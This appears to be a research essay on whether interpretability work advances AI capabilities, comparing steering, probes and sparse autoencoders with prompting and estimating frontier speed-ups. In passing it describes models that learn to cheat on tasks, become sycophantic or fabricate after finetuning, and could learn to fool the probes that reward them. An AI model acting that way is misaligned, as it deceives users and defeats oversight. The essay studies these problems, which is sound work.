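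Neither definition helps much in deciding whether to publish. Developers who read a paper don't care which field it came from, so its content is a better test. StreamingLLM, the massive-activations study and the register-token paper all explain a network's behaviour by examining and altering its internals, and a safety team could have published any of them. QK-Clip is a weaker case because its designers, much like the engineers who monitored activations in early deep networks, needed to know how large the scores were but not what the heads were doing. Judged by content, the claim that interpretability has had practically no effect on capabilities is false, though the measured gains are modest.

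As with induction heads, the defender's best remaining argument is that other work would have produced much of the gain anyway. Between June and September 2023, Bondarenko, Miller, Xiao and Darcet and their colleagues each proposed a way for attention to do nothing. PyTorch's standard attention module had offered two such ways since 2019, an all-zero token and a learned extra key and value, but developers of large language models had little reason to use them. Withholding any one of the four proposals would probably have delayed the fix by a few months at most. But if nobody had looked at outliers or attention weights, PyTorch's options might have stayed unused, at least until a search as broad as Qwen's found the gate.

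## Do interpretability tools improve trained models better than ordinary methods do?

The changes to attention came mostly from outside interpretability, so the field's own tools are a more direct test of P3, the premise that changes based on insight seldom survive scaling. Since 2025, several groups have compared these tools with methods that need no knowledge of a model's internals, such as writing a better prompt. Ordinary methods have done better in most tests of controlling what a model writes. Tools that read activations do better at detection, and one company's results suggest that they can make some kinds of training much cheaper.

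### Three tools

All three tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. Let *h* be the list of activations for one token at one layer.

- A steering vector is a direction *v* that people add to the activations while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The simplest way to find *v* is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't.
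- A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* and checks whether it passes a threshold.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates *h* as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty for each active feature, and needs no labels. Afterwards a language model usually guesses what each feature means from the texts that activate it most. People can then use a feature for steering or for detection.

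### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested these tools against prompting and finetuning (further training on examples) in two Gemma models from Google, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Potts, who defends interpretability against the bitter lesson, was on the team. For each of 500 concepts per test, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they generated 144 training examples. The models then answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed them to bring in the concept. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the researchers combined the points with a harmonic mean:

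score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model produce incoherent text about a topic such as bridges.

For detection, the researchers measured how often a method ranked a text containing the concept above a text without it, where 0.5 is chance. The steering scores below are averages over two layers of each model.

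| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on examples | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
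| Counting words | not tested | not tested | 0.914 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but almost the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept may not be useful for steering the model toward it. The best detectors beat prompting only narrowly. Even counting words came close, probably because the generated examples tended to use obvious vocabulary.

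The steering results fit P3. Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 grew from 0.14 points in the smaller model to 0.56 in the larger one. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting improves with scale without any extra work, while the steering methods scored about the same in both models. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The choice of concepts may have affected the scores. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and these labels often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly criticises the concepts as often fine-grained and not organised by subject or level of detail. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following.

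### Attempts to reverse the result

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected the labels were at fault. They matched features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma to the tags people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. With features chosen this way, sparse autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA for several forums. Prompting also improved, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and it stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

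Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did beat prompting. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it shifts some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods push every token equally. Their method lets the activations determine the strength:

*h* → *h* + α × max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*) × *v*

They trained *w*, *b* and *v* at every layer to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt causes. On one layer's set of AxBench concepts for each model, this method scored 0.871 in the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 in the larger model, compared with 1.075. Its lead over prompting was 19% in the smaller model and 4% in the larger one. In the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

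Prompting still did better than steering on some tests of whether a model follows formatting instructions. With the larger Gemma, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best steering method. Combining the two raised the success rate to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. That is a real improvement in a useful skill, although the models had at most 9 billion parameters and the steering method itself learns from prompts.

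Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, offers an automatic steering method called Autosteer. *Mind the Coherence Gap* independently tested it on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using ten goals and 30 prompts for each, and concluded that prompting remained the cheapest and most reliable way to control the models.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders would beat simple alternatives. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They thought that a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental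 patterns in the training examples.

The opposite happened in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. An ordinary linear probe detected the new jailbreaks almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. A single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About twenty features together could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information, since linear probes also did worse when given its approximation instead of the original activations.

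The team gave sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority but did not conclude that the tool was useless. It acknowledged that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might have failed this test. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results on many datasets, with no consistent gain from adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers point out that most earlier studies judged the tool by how accurately it reconstructed activations, not by its value for a practical task.

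These results count against sparse autoencoders but not against reading a model's internals in general, because linear probes also read internals. A probe takes little extra compute to run, since the model has already computed the activations. János Kramár and other researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that similar probes now help detect misuse of Gemini, Google's leading model. This use makes Gemini safer to offer to the public but doesn't make it more capable.

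### Steering during training

Finetuning can teach a model behavior that nobody intended. For example, a model trained on flattering answers may start to flatter everyone. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to obtain one automatically from a description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

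Chen and colleagues proposed adding this vector during finetuning and removing it afterwards, which they called preventative steering. Pushing a model towards flattery during finetuning can prevent it from learning to flatter. Suppose that fitting the training examples requires a shift of three units in the flattery direction. Without steering, gradient descent changes the weights until they supply all three. If the vector already supplies them, gradient descent does not need to change the weights to produce them, and the model is no more flattering than before once the developer removes the vector. This account is idealised, and in practice the protection is partial.

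In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Finetuning on bad examples raised the unwanted traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to 28% in one model but only to 60% and 76% in the others, and the tendency to make things up stayed at 70% or more in all three. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so the method had little effect on general ability.

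Preventative steering did change how the models responded to harmful requests. Steering against made-up answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 91% to 6% in the largest model, while steering against sycophancy raised it from 8% to 12% in another model. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* after checking its effect on general ability but not on refusals.

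The simplest alternative is to delete the bad examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) explains that this fails when the same examples contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour, because deleting them leaves little to learn from. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers another alternative that needs no access to the model's internals. The developer adds a prompt during training that tells the model to behave badly, then leaves it out later. As with the steering vector, the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training needs to change the weights less.

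*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each experiment had one trait to keep and one to suppress. Prompting and preventative steering balanced the two goals differently, and neither was better overall. Steering had an advantage when no prompt could produce the unwanted behaviour. It worked in two of three such experiments, while prompting was among the weakest methods. In one of the three, the training answers were in French written in a cipher, which the model could not produce on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without the cipher.

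The researchers' own method did well in all three. They train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on the bad behaviour alone. They then freeze it, train a second adapter on the real task, and discard the first. The method doesn't require finding a direction or interpreting activations. Across the nine experiments, versions of it gave the best compromises, though the margins of error were too wide to say by how much.

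An ordinary method matched or beat preventative steering here, and an ordinary method also has the better record at a leading laboratory. Riché and colleagues cite Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning cut by 75–90% the broader misbehaviour that follows when a model learns to cheat on tasks. There appears to be no public confirmation that a frontier developer uses preventative steering to train its main models.

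### Features as rewards

Goodfire makes the best case for interpretability as a training tool. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company expects the field to improve how people train, edit and distil models. It argues that safety alone would justify the work but is not its only purpose. Goodfire's results deserve attention, but the company has a commercial interest in them.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to make fewer false claims. Reinforcement learning for accuracy normally requires paying for a stronger model that uses web searches to check every attempt, so they replaced that model with probes.

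1. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false.
2. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to find factual claims and predict which were false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it.
4. Other probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, scored the withdrawals and corrections, and training reinforced those with high scores.

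The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. The rest came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and their effect of making the rest of the answer more careful accounted for 35. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made around 31% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit did not require the new training.

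The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so the gain did not come from saying less. It performed about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its score on school mathematics rose from 72.3 to 73.0.

The probes made a larger difference to cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,818, while the researchers estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Training the probes also required labels from Gemini, but a developer pays for those only once. The researchers also prompted Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. When they used each method to pick the best of 256 attempts, the probes' picks were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its errors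 that was missing from its written grades.

That comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma graded without that training. A small reward model trained on the same labels, reading only the text, would be a stronger baseline. Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the evaluation. Training against a probe also risks teaching the model to fool it. The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to prevent this and saw no sign of it, but they accept that longer training might change that.

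### Choosing and cleaning data

While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. All the harmful examples in their data were commands, so a detector could have scored well using punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the sparse autoencoders. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods find such flaws about as well.

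Alibaba's Qwen team goes furthest among large developers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters, and several ways to use them in development:

- To detect toxic text, the team picked a few features that are active more often on toxic examples than on clean ones. This gave an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, above 0.90 in English. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for nearly the same result.
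- To improve safety training, the team looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, wrote new examples for them, and kept only those that did activate the intended feature.
- To stop models from slipping into Chinese in the middle of an English answer, the team added a penalty on Chinese-language features during finetuning.
- To reduce endless repetition, the team steered a model into repeating itself, which supplied reinforcement learning with examples of a rare fault.

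Toxicity features found in English worked better on other languages in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a 1.7-billion-parameter one. This is a small sign that such tools can improve with scale, contrary to P3. Still, the obvious alternative for detecting toxic text is a linear probe trained on the same few hundred examples, the kind of method that did best in DeepMind's test. The team had also already trained the Qwen models it used, so the report doesn't show that sparse autoencoders helped produce them.

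*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) applies the idea to choosing and ordering examples for reinforcement learning. For each example, the method calculates which sparse-autoencoder features in a small model would change most if the model took a training step on it. Developers can then select examples by their likely effect on a model's internals as well as by topic or length. If results from small models hold for large ones, this analysis would add little to the cost of a large training run.

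### Where ordinary methods do not win

| Task | Best tool that uses internals | Largest model tested | Strongest ordinary rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model write about a concept | Steering that imitates prompts | 9 billion parameters | Prompting | Steering slightly ahead on AxBench, behind on some format tests |
| Detecting a concept | Linear probe or difference between averages | 9 billion | Prompting a language model | Internals slightly ahead |
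| Keeping out an unwanted trait | Preventative steering | 70 billion | Inoculation prompts and adapters | Level with prompts, probably behind adapters |
| Scoring factual corrections | Probes as rewards | 12 billion | Gemini with web search | About 90 times cheaper by Goodfire's estimate |
| Finding toxic or flawed data | Sparse-autoencoder features | 9 billion | Simple classifiers | No clear advantage |

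Using a model's internals helps most when its activations already contain the answer and other ways of getting it are expensive or unreliable. A fact-checker with web access is expensive, and a prompt is unreliable if the model can't or won't follow it. A steering vector adds little when a developer can just tell the model what to do. The tools that beat ordinary methods are also the simplest. A linear probe requires labelled examples and some arithmetic, but no understanding of how the network works, so its success is weak evidence of what mechanistic interpretability could achieve.

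The evidence for P3 is mixed and comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The steering results are consistent with P3, because the best method's advantage shrank as the model grew. No similar trend has appeared for probes. None of these experiments measured a compute-equivalent gain, and most of the tools changed a model's behaviour but left its general ability about the same. The clearest exceptions are the improvement in following format instructions and Goodfire's cheaper rewards, and it isn't publicly known whether any frontier developer uses either method.

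## Do these gains advance the frontier or only cut costs?

Goodfire estimates that its probes made one kind of training reward about 90 times cheaper, but the model it trained with them scored about the same as before on general tests. A defender of the reply can accept many such savings and still deny that interpretability makes the most capable systems more capable. This defence distinguishes frontier-advancing spillover, which improves the best capability anyone has or brings that improvement sooner, from cost-reducing spillover, which makes an existing capability cheaper. Anyone who expects the worst dangers from the most capable systems will worry mainly about frontier-advancing spillover, because it shortens the time before those systems exist.

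### Two effects of one saving

A cheaper way to train a model usually both cuts costs and advances the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which a given performance costs less to reach, and a performance effect, in which a given budget yields better performance. It adapts this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people could then afford such a classifier, and anyone with $1,000 could train a better one. Developers with large budgets therefore tend to stay ahead, unless performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits.

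A defender can't dismiss a training improvement just because its inventors presented it as a way to save compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, comes closer to only saving compute. The Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed about 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation alone doesn't help the leading developer surpass that model.

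### From efficiency to weeks

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, and that a finding multiplies training efficiency by *g*. The finding brings the frontier forward by Δ years, where Δ is the time that ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same factor:

G^Δ = *g*, so Δ = ln *g* / ln G

If training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, *G* is 12. A finding with *g* = 1.3 then brings the frontier forward by ln 1.3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.11 years, or five to six weeks.

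Growth may well be faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts frontier training compute growth at fivefold a year. Multiplying that by the newsletter's guess of tenfold software progress would give a G of 50.

| Efficiency gain, *g* | Weeks gained if G = 12 | Weeks gained if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 48 | 31 |

The 1.44-fold gain from rotary encodings equals about three months of growth in training compute alone, or less than eight weeks of growth once software is included (G = 12).

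If the logarithm of effective compute grew twice as fast, every figure in the table would halve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports a doubled pace at Anthropic, which might suggest such growth. The smaller figures would be only partly reassuring, because the finding would still add as much capability as before, and would save fewer weeks only because each week would bring more progress.

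The formula assumes that the leading developers adopt the finding everywhere, that it does not overlap with their other improvements, and that nobody else would have found it soon. Relaxing any of these assumptions lowers the 5.5-week figure.

Adoption can be incomplete because a developer rejects the change, as MiniMax rejected the learned sink term, and so gains nothing from it. It can also be incomplete because the change helps with only part of the work. If the change makes only half of a training run 1.3 times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.13 times as efficient, which is worth 2.6 weeks.

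Overlap can be more severe. When Gundlach and colleagues tested four transformer components together, the combined gain was less than a quarter, on a logarithmic scale, of what the separate tests suggested. If a finding with *g* = 1.3 kept the same share of its gain, it would bring the frontier forward by little more than a week.

Independent discovery limits how long the advance lasts. If another team would have had the same idea six months later, the frontier is 5.5 weeks ahead for those six months, then roughly where it would have been anyway. The paper would bring forward a dangerous capability due in three months but have little effect on when one due in three years arrives.

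The formula can also underestimate how far a gain brings the frontier forward. It needs the value of *g* at the scale of the leading models, which a small experiment may not reveal. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, in which the gain is 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A researcher who measured only the smaller run would expect to bring the frontier forward by two weeks, but would actually bring it forward by more than six months. The formula also ignores any effect on the pace of later research.

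### How savings reach the frontier

The most direct way for a saving to advance the frontier is to spend the saved compute on a larger training run. Savings from running models can also fund training. Epoch AI infers from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If a change in architecture had cut the cost of running them by a quarter, it would have freed about $675 million, enough to buy 16% more compute for research and training. With G = 12, that is worth about three weeks, if Anthropic spent all of it this way rather than cutting prices or serving more customers.

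More efficient text generation affects capabilities more directly in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many attempts at each task before training can reinforce the good ones. Suppose writing these attempts takes 70% of the compute in a training run. If a new design halves the compute needed to write them, the run needs 35% less compute in total, and the same chips can process about 1.5 times as many attempts in the same time. A hybrid model with a few attention layers could therefore become more capable through reinforcement learning even if it predicts text no better than an ordinary transformer.

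Cheaper processing of long texts can make new tasks practical, such as having an agent work through a large collection of code. Developers will give up some accuracy for this. The Kimi Team found that doubling the number of attention heads in test models lowered the loss by 0.5–1.2%. But using 128 heads instead of 64 in K2 would have required 83% more computation to run the model on a 128,000-token text, so Moonshot kept 64. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) combines a gate like Qwen's with attention to only some earlier tokens, and reports that reading a 128,000-token text costs about eleven times less. The saving comes from attending to fewer tokens, while the gate makes training more stable and allows twice the learning rate.

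Savings can also go toward more experiments, which affects the pace of progress as well as its current level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. In the model that Tadepalli uses, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so a finding that lets the same chips run 1.3 times as many experiments would speed up software progress by 12.5% (1.3^0.45 = 1.125). If software otherwise improves threefold a year and G is 12, this adds nearly three weeks of progress each year. After two years, the faster pace would have contributed as much as the one-off gain of 5.5 weeks. Both effects would end once other people found the same improvement.

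### When savings leave the frontier where it was

Some savings go to customers as lower prices, or let people run a model on a smaller device. Research on outlier features, for example, let large models run on smaller devices by roughly halving the memory they needed. Lower prices and smaller devices don't make the best available model more capable by themselves, although customers may spend the savings on longer reasoning. *How Amazon, Google, Broadcom, and Anthropic Are Rewriting the Rules* cites estimates from MIT FutureTech, a research group, that the price per token for frontier models falls five- to tenfold a year while running models at the frontier gets three to eighteen times more expensive. Running them gets more expensive despite cheaper tokens because better performance takes many more tokens.

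Other savings help trailing developers catch up. The MIRI estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year measures this kind of progress, so using it as the software part of G would be a mistake. A published finding may help followers most if the leaders already know it. Anthropic evidently thinks it has such knowledge, since it redacted parts of the METR assessment.

Developers who catch up to the frontier can increase risk even if the frontier does not advance. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to appear first in models from the largest investors and then to spread as costs fall. Before they spread, the leading developers can warn governments and use their own models to repair vulnerable software. Once a follower releases the weights of a model with the same capabilities, nobody can withdraw them. Accidents also become more likely,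 and agreements harder to reach, when more developers have dangerous models.

Defenders can have little time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Suppose a safety researcher publishes an improvement that the leaders already use privately. If it multiplies effective compute by 1.3 (*g* = 1.3) and the followers' effective compute otherwise grows twelvefold a year, the followers gain five to six weeks, or about a fifth of the time left for defence. If the leaders did not know of the improvement either, both groups reach a given capability earlier and the gap between them stays about the same.

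The defence that interpretability "only cuts costs" has some force against the fear that the most advanced system will escape human control, but little against the fear that criminals will get hold of capabilities that a few companies already have.

### Sorting the documented cases

In the table below, "frontier" means a change improved results and could raise the best performance in its field, "cost" means it mainly saved memory, time or money, and "stability" means it kept a training run from failing.

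| Finding | What it saved or enabled | Evidence of adoption | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in AlexNet's filters | ImageNet error fell from 18.1% to 16.5% | Influenced VGG, later obsolete | Frontier, in vision |
| Corrected initial weights | A 30-layer network could learn | Principle survives in GPT-2 and μP | Stability |
| Batch normalisation, despite a doubtful explanation | Up to 14 times fewer training steps | Related methods in leading language models | Frontier and stability |
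| Induction heads, through H3 and Mamba | Faster generation and less memory for long texts | Hunyuan-TurboS, Nemotron 3 | Cost |
| Outlier features | About half the memory to run a model | Open-source compression software | Cost |
| Attention sinks | Short attention windows without a loss of quality | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 | Cost |
| Register tokens | Better maps for locating objects | DINOv3 | Frontier, in vision |
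| Gated attention | 4.4% lower perplexity, higher learning rates | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 | Frontier and stability |
| Runaway attention scores | Large runs without failures | Google's 22-billion-parameter vision model, Kimi K2, Motif 3 | Stability |
| p-RoPE | About 0.5% lower perplexity on one dataset | Gemma 4 | Unclear |
| Probes as rewards | Rewards about 90 times cheaper | None public | Cost |

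Some of the evidence of adoption is thin, because it confirms that developers used a design but not that the design made their models better. The reference list of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) includes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, with titles that describe them as efficient hybrids of Mamba and the transformer. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among the models with gated attention.

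Among recent changes to language models, gated attention is the strongest candidate for having advanced the frontier. Qiu and colleagues found that it added less than 2% to the running time, so the improvement did not come from using much more compute. But they found the design mainly by search and inspected attention sinks afterwards, which makes it a weak example of spillover from interpretability. They also did not measure a compute-equivalent gain, so we have no reliable *g* for the formula.

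None of the findings that clearly began with inspection has been shown to advance the frontier of language model capability. On the public evidence, the defender's fallback position holds for language models, though the early vision cases count against it. But the gaps in that evidence favour the defender. The most capable models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't publish their designs, while most of the adoption in the table comes from open-weight developers some months behind them. A "cost" label also describes only the measured effect. Nobody outside Tencent or Xiaomi can tell how much of the compute they saved went into larger runs or more reinforcement learning.

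### Fixes that keep a run from failing

Stability fixes are hard to classify as either advancing the frontier or only cutting costs. When a run would fail without the fix, *g* has no finite value, and neither does ln *g* / ln G. But the fix can't have brought the frontier forward by an infinite time. The actual time depends on what the developer would have done without it.

Moonshot's training of K2 shows how to put a limit on that value. According to the Kimi Team, attention scores often exploded with the Muon optimiser and less often with AdamW. Without QK-Clip, Moonshot could probably have gone back to AdamW and lost Muon's advantage. Jordan and colleagues put that advantage at a factor of about 1.5 in the speedrun, and a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts it at about 2. With G = 12, losing it would have set Moonshot back by two to a little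 over three months. QK-Clip was worth at most that much to Moonshot, and less if its engineers would soon have found another way to control the scores.

Developers often have such alternatives. VGG's team trained its deep networks in stages before anyone published the corrected weights. Qiu and colleagues improved a 48-layer model that did badly at a high learning rate by adding a normalisation step instead of a gate. Even then, it did barely better than an ordinary model at a lower rate. A fix matters most when the alternatives also fail, which developers discover only at large scale.

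Even a published fix may need more work before it helps someone else. *Motif 3* (2026) adopted QK-Clip, but several heads in its model share the same keys. In preliminary tests, repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. The team had to change how it divided the clipping between queries and keys.

Stability fixes also complicate the estimates behind P1, the premise that AI capability grows mostly through compute, data and general methods. When a fix lets a developer train a larger model at the usual efficiency, the estimates show more compute and no software progress. Some of the growth attributed to compute therefore depended on engineers who measured what was going wrong inside their networks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about the engineering that keeps ever larger clusters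 of chips busy. From outside, a company that succeeds at this seems to have used more compute without improving its software.

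## What can a short list of successes prove?

Researchers have studied the insides of neural networks for decades, and the documented capability gains from this work are few and mostly modest. Defenders of the reply infer that the next interpretability paper carries little danger. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary paper but weaker for the field as a whole, because a short list of cases is poor evidence about rare large advances, and some kinds of gain would never be documented.

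### Rare large advances

Chan used the bitter lesson to play down H3, but granted in the same comment that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gives a possible example involving superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a breakthrough in understanding superposition could lead to architectures that need only a tenth as much compute as transformers. They expected less danger from a sparse coding scheme, such as sparse autoencoders, than from a fundamental insight that lets people decode overlapping features everywhere in a network.

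Suppose, purely for illustration, that one paper in 50 makes training 2% more efficient and one in 1,000 makes it ten times as efficient, and that nobody else would have found either improvement. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, a thousand papers have these expected effects:

| Result of a paper | Probability | Weeks gained each time | Expected weeks per 1,000 papers |
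|---|---|---|---|
| 2% gain | 1 in 50 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Tenfold gain | 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 48 |

The rare tenfold gain accounts for about 85% of the expected effect, but there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that the first 300 papers don't include one. Someone who followed those papers would probably have seen about six tiny improvements and concluded that the field was harmless.

More generally, if each of *n* papers has the same probability *p* of producing a large advance, the probability that none does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* that a run of *n* failures leaves open at 95% confidence:

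(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*

| Papers without a large advance | Upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Five harmless papers therefore rule out very little. A thousand would rule out a rate much above three per thousand, but at that rate the next thousand papers would still bring the frontier forward by nearly three years if each advance were tenfold. A single success among the *n* papers raises the upper bound on the rate only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Chan was right that one case such as H3 should not change anyone's mind much, and neither should one more failure.

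The bound also assumes that every paper has the same chance of advancing capabilities and that this chance doesn't change over time. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a paper reporting one more circuit carries very little risk, so a thousand such papers are poor evidence about the risk from a fundamental insight. If interpretability tools are improving, later papers could do more for capabilities than early ones did. Last year's papers have also had little time to contribute to any advances.

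A defender can answer that any branch of machine-learning research might produce a tenfold gain, and that people who are trying to produce one are more likely to succeed. A participant in the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that getting more out of training is hard and many people are attempting it, so research with another aim will rarely manage it by accident. This fits the history, since the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the software progress that Gundlach and colleagues could identify, and neither came from inspecting trained networks. But these are only two cases, and even if half of all large advances came from inspection, there would be a 25% chance that neither of these did.

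### Influence that nobody cites

In 2024 a forum user compared interpretability with NASA's rockets. They guessed that NASA's budget would have been much smaller if its work had not overlapped with ballistic missiles, and suspected that interpretability was popular partly because it could also make AI more capable. One commenter disputed the history, pointing out that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles and that NASA tended to modify existing military rockets.

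Another commenter doubted that interpretability had helped capabilities at all, and thought nobody had yet used it to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", meaning one that would not have happened otherwise. The commenter considered papers that introduce a new technique weak evidence that the technique is any good, and news articles about them worthless. The commenter also thought interpretability was popular because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback.

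Someone else offered to bet against this. The commenter argued that Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning, and that his work had probably improved many decisions about capabilities. The commenter compared it to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook popular with many of the field's best researchers. It is hard to name an advance that came from the book, but the commenter was confident that it had helped.

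The sceptic replied that companies have little reason to pay for such diffuse benefits, so the benefits would not explain why interpretability gets funding. That answers the post but not the worry about spillover, since an effect can be real even if nobody pays for it. The sceptic also said that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed researchers' intuitions about capabilities. The next reply discussed how companies plan for the long term and gave no example.

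In 2023, two people came close to testing this in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. They imagined asking good machine-learning engineers what others should read to become better at the job. One put the odds at about four to one that none of Olah's interpretability pieces would be among the ten most mentioned, expecting practical advice on debugging and software libraries instead. The other would bet on Olah only if a win paid two to one. So the first gave Olah about a 20% chance of making the top ten, and the second gave him between a third and a half. Neither thought it likely, and they disagreed less than their arguments suggested.

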